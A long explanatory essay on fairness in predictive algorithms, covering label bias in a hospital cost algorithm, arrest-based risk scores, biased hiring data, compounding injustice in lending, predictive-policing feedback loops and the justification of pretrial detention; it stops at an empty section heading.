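US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

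Outside researchers rarely know what a commercial algorithm predicts. This team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable, along with medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could check the scores against both costs and health.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
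| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were close to calibrated for cost, with gaps of 3% and 4%. They were far from calibrated for health, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. A count of conditions depends on diagnoses, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that people with poor access to care are often underdiagnosed. But laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

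The two results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport problems, work and childcare demands, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, even a perfect prediction of cost would have underestimated Black patients' needs.

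The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, with different target variables and again without race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Share who are Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
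| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the choice of outcome unimportant. Yet that choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the following year, which no model could know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

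Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same inputs and training method but changed the target to a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

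### Arrest as a measure of crime

Nobody can run the same test on a court's risk scores, because courts have no second record of who actually committed a crime. A hypothetical example shows what such a record might reveal. Two districts each have 400 defendants, half of them under 25. In both districts, 60% of the younger defendants and 30% of the older ones will offend again if released. The police patrol one district twice as heavily, so they arrest half of the reoffenders there and a quarter in the other. A model predicts arrest from age and district.

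| Defendants (200 in each row) | Score | Rearrested | Offend again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, under 25 | 0.30 | 60 (30%) | 120 (60%) |
| Heavily policed, 25 or over | 0.15 | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |
| Lightly policed, under 25 | 0.15 | 30 (15%) | 120 (60%) |
| Lightly policed, 25 or over | 0.075 | 15 (7.5%) | 60 (30%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated for arrest, but a score of 0.15 corresponds to a 30% chance of offending in the heavily policed district and a 60% chance in the other. A court that detains everyone who scores above 0.2 will jail the younger defendants from the first district and release equally young defendants from the second, who are just as likely to offend.

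An audit based on arrests could make matters worse. Suppose the court instead detains everyone under 25 in both districts. In each district, 60% of the people detained would have offended, so detention is equally well founded. Measured by arrests, however, the positive predictive value is 30% in the heavily policed district and 15% in the other. An auditor might conclude that the court was too harsh on the lightly policed district.

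Statistical parity does not use outcomes, so it avoids this error. It would flag the first rule, which jails half the defendants from one district and none from the other. But it gives the right answer here only because people from the two districts offend at the same rate, and the court cannot tell that from its records.

The example assumes equal offending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite two studies that estimated behaviour independently of police records. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did, because police concentrated their resources in certain areas. Cai and colleagues measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found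 that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods after they adjusted for how much people sped. Both studies concern offences that the police find by looking for them, so the results may not apply to crimes that victims report. For a similar reason, some scholars would have risk tools use only arrests for violent crime, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are thought to be less subject to bias.

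### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra inputs can make a prediction worse when the target is a stand-in for the outcome of interest, though developers usually assume that more inputs can only improve it.

Two men, one from each of the districts above, have two past arrests each. The first lives where the police catch half of all offences, so he has probably committed about four. The second lives where they catch a quarter, so he has probably committed about eight. If the average in both districts is six, and each man's future offending is halfway between his own past and that average, the first will commit five offences and be arrested 2.5 times on average, while the second will commit seven and be arrested 1.75 times. A model that uses the district as an input correctly predicts more arrests for the first man, although he will commit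 fewer crimes. A model without that input gives both men the same score, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

For models that are linear in the extra input, the general rule is to leave that input out if its correlations with the recorded outcome and the real outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike on the other inputs. Extra information still helps if the recorded outcome differs from the real one only by random error unrelated to the inputs.

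A developer can calculate the first correlation but usually has to guess the second. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this using real rearrests and simulated offending for 25,918 felony cases from a US county. Information about the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending under some of their assumptions about how neighbourhood and crime were related, but not under others.

They had better evidence for health care, from an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme. It also enrolled more Black patients. Elzayn and Goldin found that better information reduces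 the total violation of fairness criteria, but this result therefore applies to the recorded outcome and may not hold for the outcome that matters.

In hiring and admissions, the only available record is often someone's past judgement. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treating the admissions officers' scores as correct. They then raised the men's scores, lowered the women's, and trained models on the altered scores. The models' inputs were embeddings, the long lists of numbers into which a language model converts text. Although the researchers left out the applicants' stated gender, the embeddings still revealed it almost perfectly. For each point added to men's scores and subtracted from women's, the predicted difference between male and female versions of the same application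 grew by about 1.8 points.

To address this, they replaced the embeddings with scores on hundreds of specific criteria written by experts, such as past coursework and work experience. This reduced the disparities and improved measures of the quality of the admitted class. They also found that a model can be biased even when its target is correct. Even with the unaltered scores, the model based on embeddings favoured female versions of applications by about 0.6 points, though with a wide margin of error. The embeddings may have missed something relevant that was correlated with gender, leading the model to use gender in its place.

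### Parity measured against a biased record

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tested a common way of correcting biased hiring data. It used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent US employers about 40,000 résumés from invented applicants with comparable skills but different ages. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

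The team trained models to predict callbacks and treated each model's top-ranked 16% of applicants as its predicted callbacks. To correct the data, they first deleted randomly chosen older applicants whom employers had rejected, until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false positive rates, the share of applicants with no recorded callback whom the model would call back. Measured against employers' actual decisions, one model's rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants, so the correction seemed to have more than removed the bias.

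But the employers' decisions were biased. Because the résumés were comparable, the researchers knew that the callback rates should have been about equal. They estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances. Then, in the test records of those most affected, they removed callbacks from younger applicants and added callbacks for older ones until the rates matched. When measured against these corrected records, the same model's false positive rate was 4.2 percentage points higher for younger applicants. For a second model, a neural network, the gap was 9.5 points, which the paper reports as a disparity of about 10%.

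Deleting rejected older applicants had equalized the overall rates without changing the employers' decisions about the remaining applicants. When the researchers also repaired the training records, the first model's gap fell to 1.7 points.

The 10% figure is an estimate, since the experiment shows roughly how many callbacks would have to change but not which ones. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that their repair may introduce new biases, depending on which records it alters. The models also predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance. The findings still show that a fairness test's outcome can reverse when only the test records change.

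Researchers can check for this effect directly by deliberately corrupting the records. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did so with software that outlines objects in pictures. In one dataset, as corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap in performance between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

### Would accuracy about the right thing be enough?

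A defender of accuracy can reply that none of these models was accurate in the sense that matters. The health software estimated need incorrectly, and a model trained on arrests may predict crime incorrectly. If so, these cases do not show that an accurate decision can be unjust.

This reply is largely right when the record gets a fact wrong. In the policing example, if the model predicted offending, the younger defendants in the two districts would get the same score, and the complaint about unequal policing would no longer apply to the court's decision. Changing the target also removed most of the measured gap in the health case. But courts can't check whether a model meets this standard, because a vendor can show that its scores match arrests but not that they match crimes.

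The reply also depends on a judgement about which target is right. The health programme was partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable. Someone who says the software should have predicted illness assumes that extra care should go to the sickest patients. Another view is that it should go to those who would benefit most, and health systems assumed that these were the same people. Better data could identify both groups but could not show which should come first. If "accuracy" includes choosing the right target, its definition already contains part of what justice requires.

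For some decisions, there may be no single fact to be accurate about. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) argues that no one measurable attribute can fully capture what makes a "successful student". A university could use grades, graduation or later achievements, and each would favour different applicants. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that an evaluation can depend heavily on which stand-in the evaluator picks. An algorithm might also pass the evaluation while strongly predicting something it should not, such as race.

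A failure of accuracy may also be an injustice. The Stanford entry leaves open when a data error is unfair as well as mistaken, but suggests that this may depend on what caused the error and how serious its effects are. The health case looks like an injustice on both counts, because the error arose from unequal care and made it harder for sick people to get help.

Other complaints would remain even if the records were perfect. If a court could observe every crime, two groups might still offend at different rates, and imperfect predictions would again lead to the dispute over error rates. Earlier injustice might also have caused the differences that the court correctly recorded.

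## Can a correct prediction about an unjust world wrong the person it describes?

More accurate data cannot remove an injustice that the data already reflect correctly. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, imagines a borrower, Darnell, who earns less than he otherwise would because employers have discriminated against him as a Black man. He applies for a mortgage. Suppose the lender's score is calibrated, predicts the outcome the lender actually cares about, and correctly gives Darnell a higher risk of default than he would have had without the discrimination.

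The figures in this example are invented. The lender gains $1,000 if a borrower repays and loses $4,000 if he defaults, so it breaks even at a default risk of 0.2 and refuses everyone above that. Darnell's risk would have been 0.15 if employers had treated him fairly, but it is 0.25, so the lender turns him down.

### Compounding injustice

Hellman argues that the lender has a moral reason not to do this, because it would compound the earlier injustice. A decision maker compounds an injustice when two things are true:

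- The decision makes the harm of the injustice worse or more lasting.
- The decision maker's reason for acting is the injustice itself or one of its immediate effects.

Both seem true of the lender. Discrimination already lowered Darnell's salary, and now he can't buy a house either, because the lender counts that salary against him. In an earlier chapter, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) traces the idea to a 1969 US appeals court ruling that prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs.

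A more accurate model would not help Darnell, since the current one makes no mistake about him. Different inputs may not help either. The lender could replace income with credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have affected all three, because it can leave people short of money, damage their health and make them less likely to marry. Hellman would have lenders search deliberately for predictors that injustice has affected less, though she accepts that they may not find any that work as well.

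Hellman doesn't think the lender must always approve the loan. The reason not to compound an injustice is significant, but other reasons can outweigh it. A woman may leave an abusive partner even if he is abusive because someone abused him, although his history might count in favour of giving him time to get help. In lending and hiring, Hellman allows that the reason may matter only at the margins. With the figures above, a loan to Darnell has an expected loss of $250. For someone whose risk was 0.5, the expected loss would be $1,500, and the same moral reason might not be enough to justify the loan.

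The lender usually can't be sure why an applicant is poor. Hellman answers that the lender should act on the best evidence it has, and that the reason is weaker when injustice is less likely to explain the applicant's poverty.

### Inequality that follows race

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, also thinks that accurate predictions can be morally troubling, but he looks to their future effects. His concern is patterned inequality, by which he means inequality that follows race, sex or another trait with great social significance. He argues that it does more damage than an equally unequal distribution without the pattern, for three reasons:

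- Employers and others start to treat the visible trait as evidence about people's abilities, and people adjust their own choices to what they expect.
- Where neighbourhoods and social networks are segregated, one person's bad luck also reduces the opportunities of the people around them.
- Stigma leads others to see the group's disadvantages as normal, or as its own fault.

Lending only to the applicants most likely to repay tends to keep disadvantaged people at a disadvantage. This would happen even if lenders could foresee every default, because people who have had fewer opportunities will be less able to repay on average. Imperfect prediction makes it worse, because disadvantaged people who would repay often have trouble showing it, a problem Grant calls evidentiary unfairness.

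Eidelson holds that the history behind the pattern does not matter in itself, and that the reasons to reduce the inequality would be just as strong if it had come about innocently. The two theories therefore disagree about applicants who pose the same risk.

| Why the applicant's risk is 0.25 | Would refusal compound an injustice? | Would a loan help to break the racial pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| He is Black, and employers discriminated against him | Yes | Yes |
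| He is white, and an employer stole his wages | Yes | No |
| He is Black, and his business failed through bad luck | No | Yes |
| He is white, and his business failed through bad luck | No | No |

Hellman is more confident that there is a reason not to compound injustice than that there is a reason not to compound misfortune. She leaves the second question open, but such a reason could cover the last two rows.

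### Does the history matter in itself?

Eidelson argues that other concerns explain the appeal of Hellman's examples. One is that people who are already badly off should get priority. In Hellman's best-known case, a life insurer charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die while insured. It seems wrong to add to this woman's burdens, but it might seem just as wrong if a disease had put her at the same risk.

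His other explanation is that an insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing variable can seem to accept it. Eidelson thinks this concern disappears when the decision maker uses a trait that would be relevant in any society. Suppose a state refuses early release to prisoners whose personality tests show a tendency to violence, and one of them would have had a different result if nobody had abused him as a child. The state isn't making use of the abuse, since it would give the same test in a world without abuse. Eidelson concludes that the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for his situation.

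Darnell's case is closer to the personality test than to the insurer, because lenders would look at income even in a perfectly just society. Hellman anticipated part of this objection with the example of Aliyah, who lacks the skills employters want because the state underfunded her school. The employer rejects her for her skills, not her schooling, but Hellman holds that it still bears some responsibility because it chooses its criteria knowing that schools are unjustly funded. In her reply to Eidelson, she agrees that patterned inequality is harmful but denies that it explains all the unease about algorithmic prediction. She also suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions about whether compounding an injustice is wrong in itself.

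Lippert-Rasmussen's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* also argues that some of the appeal of a duty not to compound injustice is really due to a separate duty of proportionality. It adds that tools such as COMPAS rarely breach some versions of the duty not to compound injustice.

Eidelson argues persuasively that the lender's reasons matter less than Hellman thinks. If the lender refuses both Darnell and a man whose business failed, for the same reason and with the same consequences, it is hard to see why only refusing Darnell should implicate the lender in someone else's wrong. But under Eidelson's own theory, Darnell has little to complain about on his own behalf. The main reason to lend to him is that doing so would improve a pattern that harms many people, and that reason does not apply to an equally poor white applicant. Eidelson does allow that a lender that ignores the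 pattern may express a troubling willingness to let it continue, which the people harmed by it could resent.

### Who should pay, and would the loan help?

A lender could reply that it did not discriminate against Darnell and that repairing the damage is the state's job. Hellman agrees that the state bears more responsibility than an employer for the effects of bad schools, but denies that this frees the employer of all responsibility. Eidelson, who is closer to the lender's view, says that a company that held back from competing with a recently robbed shop would be giving charity, probably to the wrong recipient, since other people need the money more.

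Competition is also a problem for a lender acting alone. Lending to 100 people like Darnell would lose $25,000. Spread over 10,000 borrowers, that is only $2.50 each, but rivals that refused people like Darnell could charge everyone else less. Hellman suggests that a law may be necessary so that companies that do the right thing don't lose customers to those that don't. She cites a count of 42 US states that ban at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

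None of this excuses a court or a welfare office, because both act for the state. A government that underfunded a defendant's school can hardly say that someone else is responsible for the consequences.

Lending to Darnell could also hurt him. Of 100 borrowers with his risk, 75 will repay and 25 will default, and some who default may lose their homes or go bankrupt. If a default does more than three times as much harm as a successful loan does good, the loans will leave these borrowers worse off on average. Eidelson accepts that his argument would then favour the stricter lending criteria, even though they exclude more Black applicants. Hellman's argument would be much weaker too, because refusing Darnell a loan that is bad for him does not obviously add to the harm he has suffered.

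This objection depends on the facts about default, and it applies better to a refusal meant to protect the borrower than to one meant to protect the lender. Darnell may reasonably want to take a 25% risk. The lender might also be able to reduce the harm by offering a smaller loan or letting him pause payments if he loses his job.

### Would the evidence survive in a just world?

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, examine a different link between a prediction and past wrongs by comparing two systems that direct police. One sends patrols to neighbourhoods with a record of high crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, this system searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area.

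Segregation and disinvestment have helped concentrate violent crime in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems send more officers there, and innocent residents face more mistaken stops and arrests. Over-policing could make the predictive system's errors worse, but the police could require stronger evidence before acting on its forecasts, until the two systems had the same false positive rates. Loi and colleagues think the predictive system would still seem less fair.

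Hellman's principle does not explain the difference, because both systems add the harms of policing to those of segregation. Nor does Lazar and Stone's, since both systems operate in the same unjust society. Loi and colleagues propose a test with four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Determine whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
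3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism, and consider whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

| Evidence | What it is evidence of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage of a crime | Where the crime is and who did it | Passes, because cameras would work the same way in a just society |
| Past crime in a segregated neighbourhood | Future crime there | Fails, because without segregation and disinvestment crime would be more evenly spread |
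| Past crime at a busy station | Future crime there | Passes, because crowds would still attract pickpockets |
| A borrower's postcode | Default | Fails, because it works by reflecting racial differences in access to wealth |
| A patient's diabetes | A drug working less well | Passes if the cause is biological, even if injustice made diabetes more common |
| A patient's unstable housing | A treatment working less well | Fails, because the patient's difficulty is in storing medicine or getting to appointments |

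When evidence fails, Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about using it to punish or restrict people, but they do not propose banning it. They see the failure as an extra reason to use the evidence to help people. If unstable housing makes a treatment less effective, a hospital should offer transport or help with housing instead of refusing the treatment. A city could respond to past crime with better street lighting.

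Darnell's postcode fails the test as evidence for refusing him a loan, but his income probably passes, because people with less money would find it harder to repay even in a just society. Discrimination lowered his income, but it did not create the connection between income and repayment. The diabetes case is similar, and Loi and colleagues accept that refusing treatment in that case would still compound an injustice, so their test adds to Hellman's principle without replacing it.

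It may be hard to tell whether evidence passes this test. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only reasonable confidence about what a just world would be like, and that we can be confident, for example, that eyewitnesses would still recognise suspects. Criminal records are harder to judge. Loi and colleagues think a record might well stop predicting new offences in a just society, because unjust conditions push people to reoffend and discriminatory policing shapes the record. Eidelson says the same connection would surely exist without any earlier injustice. Past arrests and convictions are among the main inputs to the risk tools courts use, so we cannot use the test to decide the most important cases until we resolve that disagreement.

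A yes-or-no result also fits poorly when injustice has made evidence more predictive but is not the only reason it predicts. Suppose one neighbourhood has three times as much crime as another, but would have had 1.2 times as much without segregation. Its crime record would still be informative without segregation, but much less so. Many postcodes may pass the test if any remaining predictive value is enough. But if any dependence on injustice counts as failure, income may fail too, because a poor borrower with no family wealth to fall back on is more likely to default.

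### Predictions that make themselves true

The prediction about Darnell has so far only described his situation, but some predictions help cause the outcome they predict. In policing, this can happen through crime records. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month that nobody reports, and each police patrol records five of these a month wherever it works. The police have ten patrols and, by chance, start with six in district A and four in district B. Every month, a model predicts which district will have more recorded crime, and the police move one patrol there.

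| Month | Patrols (A, B) | Actual offences (A, B) | Recorded offences (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4 | 100, 100 | 30, 20 |
| 2 | 7, 3 | 100, 100 | 35, 15 |
| 3 | 8, 2 | 100, 100 | 40, 10 |
| 4 | 9, 1 | 100, 100 | 45, 5 |
| 5 | 10, 0 | 100, 100 | 50, 0 |

The model's predictions are correct every month, and the evidence for them seems to get stronger, even though both districts have the same amount of crime. If the police had started with six patrols in B, the model would have been just as accurate, and every patrol would have ended up in B. In the first four months, an analyst could discover the mistake by dividing recorded offences by patrols, which gives five per patrol in both districts. By the fifth month, this check no longer works because B has no patrols and therefore no recorded offences.

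In 2018, Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues modelled this process mathematically, with the police's daily destination drawn at random. They showed that a system that learns only from crimes the police discover can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhood regardless of the true crime rate. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for the problem by applying a published predictive policing algorithm to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They compared its targets with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was similar across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When they simulated extra patrols that increased recorded crime by 20% in the targeted places, the algorithm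 predicted with increasing confidence that those places had the most crime.

That study used real records but simulated the police response. In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when patrols followed an algorithm with days when they followed a human analyst's maps. The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly. Brantingham and Mohler helped found the company that sold the algorithm, but the results might also differ from Oakland's because the Los Angeles system predicted burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, so its data depended less on where officers went. The trial could not show whether the analyst's maps had the same bias as the algorithm.

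Patrols can also make a prediction false. An earlier analysis of the Los Angeles trial estimated that patrols following the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. A forecast can therefore increase recorded crime where officers mainly discover offences and prevent crime where they mainly deter them.

People's own choices can produce a similar loop, the first of the harms Eidelson attributes to patterned inequality. Suppose training costs a worker $2,000 and getting a job is worth $10,000. If employers hire half of the trained applicants from a group, training is worth $5,000 on average and people will pay for it. If employers expect few members of the group to have trained, and hire only one in ten of those who have, training is worth $1,000 on average, so nobody trains and the employers' expectation proves correct.

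A lender can do the same thing to a borrower through the interest rate on a loan. Suppose 15% of people like Darnell default at an interest rate of 8%, and 25% default at 16% because the payments are harder to meet. The lender charges them 8% if the model gives them a score of 0.15, and 16% if it gives them 0.25. Either score would match the resulting default rate and so be perfectly calibrated, but under the second, ten more borrowers in every 100 would default because of the rate the lender chose.

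Those ten can complain that the lender helped cause the defaults it used to justify their higher rate. This complaint does not depend on an earlier injustice or a comparison with another group. The lender cannot discover the problem by checking its scores against its records, since they match. It would have to offer the lower rate to some of these borrowers, preferably chosen at random, and see how many repay.

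## What can be unjust in a decision that treats every group the same?

Courts and welfare offices, like the lender, face complaints that involve no comparison between groups, and these would remain even if a tool had no gap between groups on any measure. Suppose that group B in the worked example had the same scores and outcomes as group A. The court would detain 60 of the 100 people in each group, with a false positive rate of 36% and a false negative rate of 16% in both. The score would be calibrated, and statistical parity would hold. Suppose also that the records are accurate and that no earlier injustice shaped them. The court would still detain 36 people across the two groups who would have stayed out of trouble.

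### Being judged by other people's behaviour

A defendant who scores 0.7 is in jail because the police rearrested 70% of earlier defendants whose records resembled hers. She had no control over those people, and she may say that the court should have treated her as an individual.

The usual reply is that all prediction generalises. Schauer makes this point about every kind of evidence, since even an eyewitness's testimony counts only because people who see something clearly are usually right about it. A judge who releases a defendant for seeming remorseful relies on a belief about remorseful people that the judge has probably never checked. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that neither people nor algorithms can avoid bias altogether, because both learn from past cases.

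Lippert-Rasmussen accepted much of this reply in 2011, but suggested that the demand for individual treatment could still mean using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. By that standard, a court fails a defendant if it ignores her file, but not merely because it uses statistics. A tool that uses nine facts about her may do better than a judge who uses two. But the standard cannot require comparing her with ever narrower groups, because the narrowest group contains only her, and nobody has a record of what she will do next.

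Eidelson interprets the demand differently. He allows decision makers to use group statistics, even about race or sex, if they also give weight to how the person has used their autonomy. Suppose two 19-year-old men have the same convictions, but the second has since left the friends he offended with and finished an apprenticeship. The PSA counts age and convictions, so it scores them alike. On Eidelson's view, a judge who relied only on the score would fail to respect the second man's choices. But Eidelson's requirement covers only choices relevant to the decision, and a duty to use the available evidence would already cover most of those. He mainly adds an explanation of why ignoring them is disrespectful as well as careless.

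There is some evidence that judges misuse the discretion this would require. According to the Stanford entry, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient bail recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

Trial courts have long resisted purely statistical proof. In a famous 1977 example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. Any given spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, and a civil court usually needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Yet it seems wrong for the organiser to win against a spectator on this evidence, since he could then win against all 1,000, including those who paid. If only 300 people had paid, the probability would be 70%, and the case would still seem too weak. But many people would accept testimony that made it 70% likely that this particular spectator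 had climbed the fence.

In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed an explanation. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably have said something different, but the organiser's statistics would have been almost the same. They added that if courts relied on such statistics, people would have less reason to obey the law, because a spectator who bought a ticket could still lose the case.

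A risk score looks more like the ticket count than the witness, because the defendant's age and record are the same whether or not she will offend. But hardly any evidence about the future could pass this test, since nobody can witness a crime that has not happened. Anyone who thinks courts may detain dangerous people therefore has to explain why they may do so on evidence that would not be enough at trial. The usual explanation is that convicting a defendant means blaming her for something, while detaining her before trial does not.

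### Jailing people for what they may do

If the state does not claim that a defendant has done wrong, it needs some other reason to lock her up. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that detention before trial is regulation, not punishment. It also held that the government's interest in safety can outweigh a person's interest in liberty, but it did not say how much risk is enough to justify detention.

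In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare being in jail with being the victim of a crime. Respondents first listed what would be hard about each, then made choices such as a month in jail or a burglary, and finally said how long in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The questions were about the respondents themselves because, as Stevenson explains in the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, people who imagine a stranger in jail tend to assume he did something bad. The median respondent thought a burglary was as bad as one day in jail, a robbery as bad as three days, and a serious assault as bad as a month.

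These answers imply a much stricter threshold than the formula at the start of this report, which counted the detention of a positive as harmless. Stevenson and Mayson reject that assumption. Since the law forbids punishment before trial, they argue, the harm to every detainee has to count in full. Let J be the harm of the detention, C the harm of the crime, and s the probability that the person would commit the crime during that time. Detention prevents more harm than it causes only if

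**s × C > J.**

A month in jail harms the person detained as much as a serious assault harms its victim, so detaining someone for a month to prevent an assault would do no net good even if the assault were certain. Two weeks in jail does about half as much harm, so detention would do net good only if the chance of an assault in those two weeks were above 50%.

Real risks are far lower. In a validation study of COMPAS, even the highest risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. In *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article for a general audience in The Appeal, Stevenson and Mayson calculate that jailing 200 such people for a month would prevent about five violent crimes. If each was a serious assault, jailing them all would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. They conclude that no existing tool can identify people who warrant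 detention.

The conclusion would hold even if these figures were far off. If only one in four violent offences led to an arrest, the monthly risk would be 10%, and jail would still do ten times as much harm as it prevented. Inexperience with incarceration does not seem to explain the answers. Nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

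But the survey covered only three crimes, which did not include rape or murder, so its results don't show that it would be wrong to detain someone who has a small chance of killing. A critic could also argue that a defendant's suffering counts for less than a victim's, because the defendant may be to blame for the danger he poses. Stevenson and Mayson consider this the hardest objection to dismiss, though they find it very difficult to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

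Better tools might seem to be the answer. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how much better they would have to be, using a relationship that also follows from Chouldechova's identity:

**PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × LR**

Suppose 3% of defendants would be rearrested for a violent offence. For half of its flags to be right, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 32. This means it would have to flag those defendants at about 32 times the rate at which it flags the others. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6, which would make 6% to 16% of their flags right. Recalibrating the scores would not help, because it leaves the defendants in the same order. The limit is much less severe for rearrest of any kind, which has base rates of 20% to 30%, but that category includes offences too minor to justify jail.

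Pollanen's estimates concern tools that rely on general facts such as past arrests. A defendant's recent threat to kill a named person is a different kind of evidence, and Stevenson and Mayson accept that detention may be justified in some cases of acute danger.

Stevenson says that she and Mayson chose a cost-benefit test because it is the law's own rationale, not because they are committed to it. Many people believe that even with perfect foresight, the state may never jail a responsible adult solely to prevent a crime, because she can still decide not to commit it. Defenders of detention can point to quarantine, which also confines people who have done nothing wrong, but an infected person cannot decide not to be infectious. And if the state confines innocent people for everyone else's benefit, it arguably owes them decent conditions and compensation. Jails rarely provide either, so an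 accurate prediction may not justify jailing someone even if it can justify confining her.

### Explanation and appeal

A defendant or a benefit claimant may also object that she cannot find out why she lost or do anything about it. An explanation could help her find a mistake and get it corrected. Some philosophers think the decision maker owes her an explanation even when the decision is right.

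Kate Vredenburgh combines the two ideas in what she calls "informed self-advocacy". People need to know in advance how an institution will decide, so that they can choose how to act, and afterwards how it did decide, so that they can correct its errors. Renée Jorgensen also emphasises advance knowledge, which she thinks is especially important in criminal law because legitimate law has to be public. If moving house raises a defendant's risk score, she cannot take that into account unless somebody tells her.

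David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them proper consideration. An official who acts on a score without knowing what it is based on cannot tell whether it left out something important about the claimant or counted something that should not matter.

If a welfare system never made mistakes, nobody would need an explanation to correct an error. Claimants would still need to know the rules to plan their lives, and they might still resent a refusal that no official could justify to them. That resentment seems reasonable when the decision is about jail or someone's only income, and less so when it is about a small discount. The distinction between these reasons for an explanation matters less in real systems, because nobody can be confident that a decision is right until the person it affects has had a chance to challenge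 it.

Human minds are opaque too, and a judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones, but they still give the defendant something to dispute on appeal. The risk that publishing the rules will help people cheat may justify keeping some details of fraud detection secret, but it is a poor reason to hide from a claimant which facts about her led to a refusal.

### Two welfare cases

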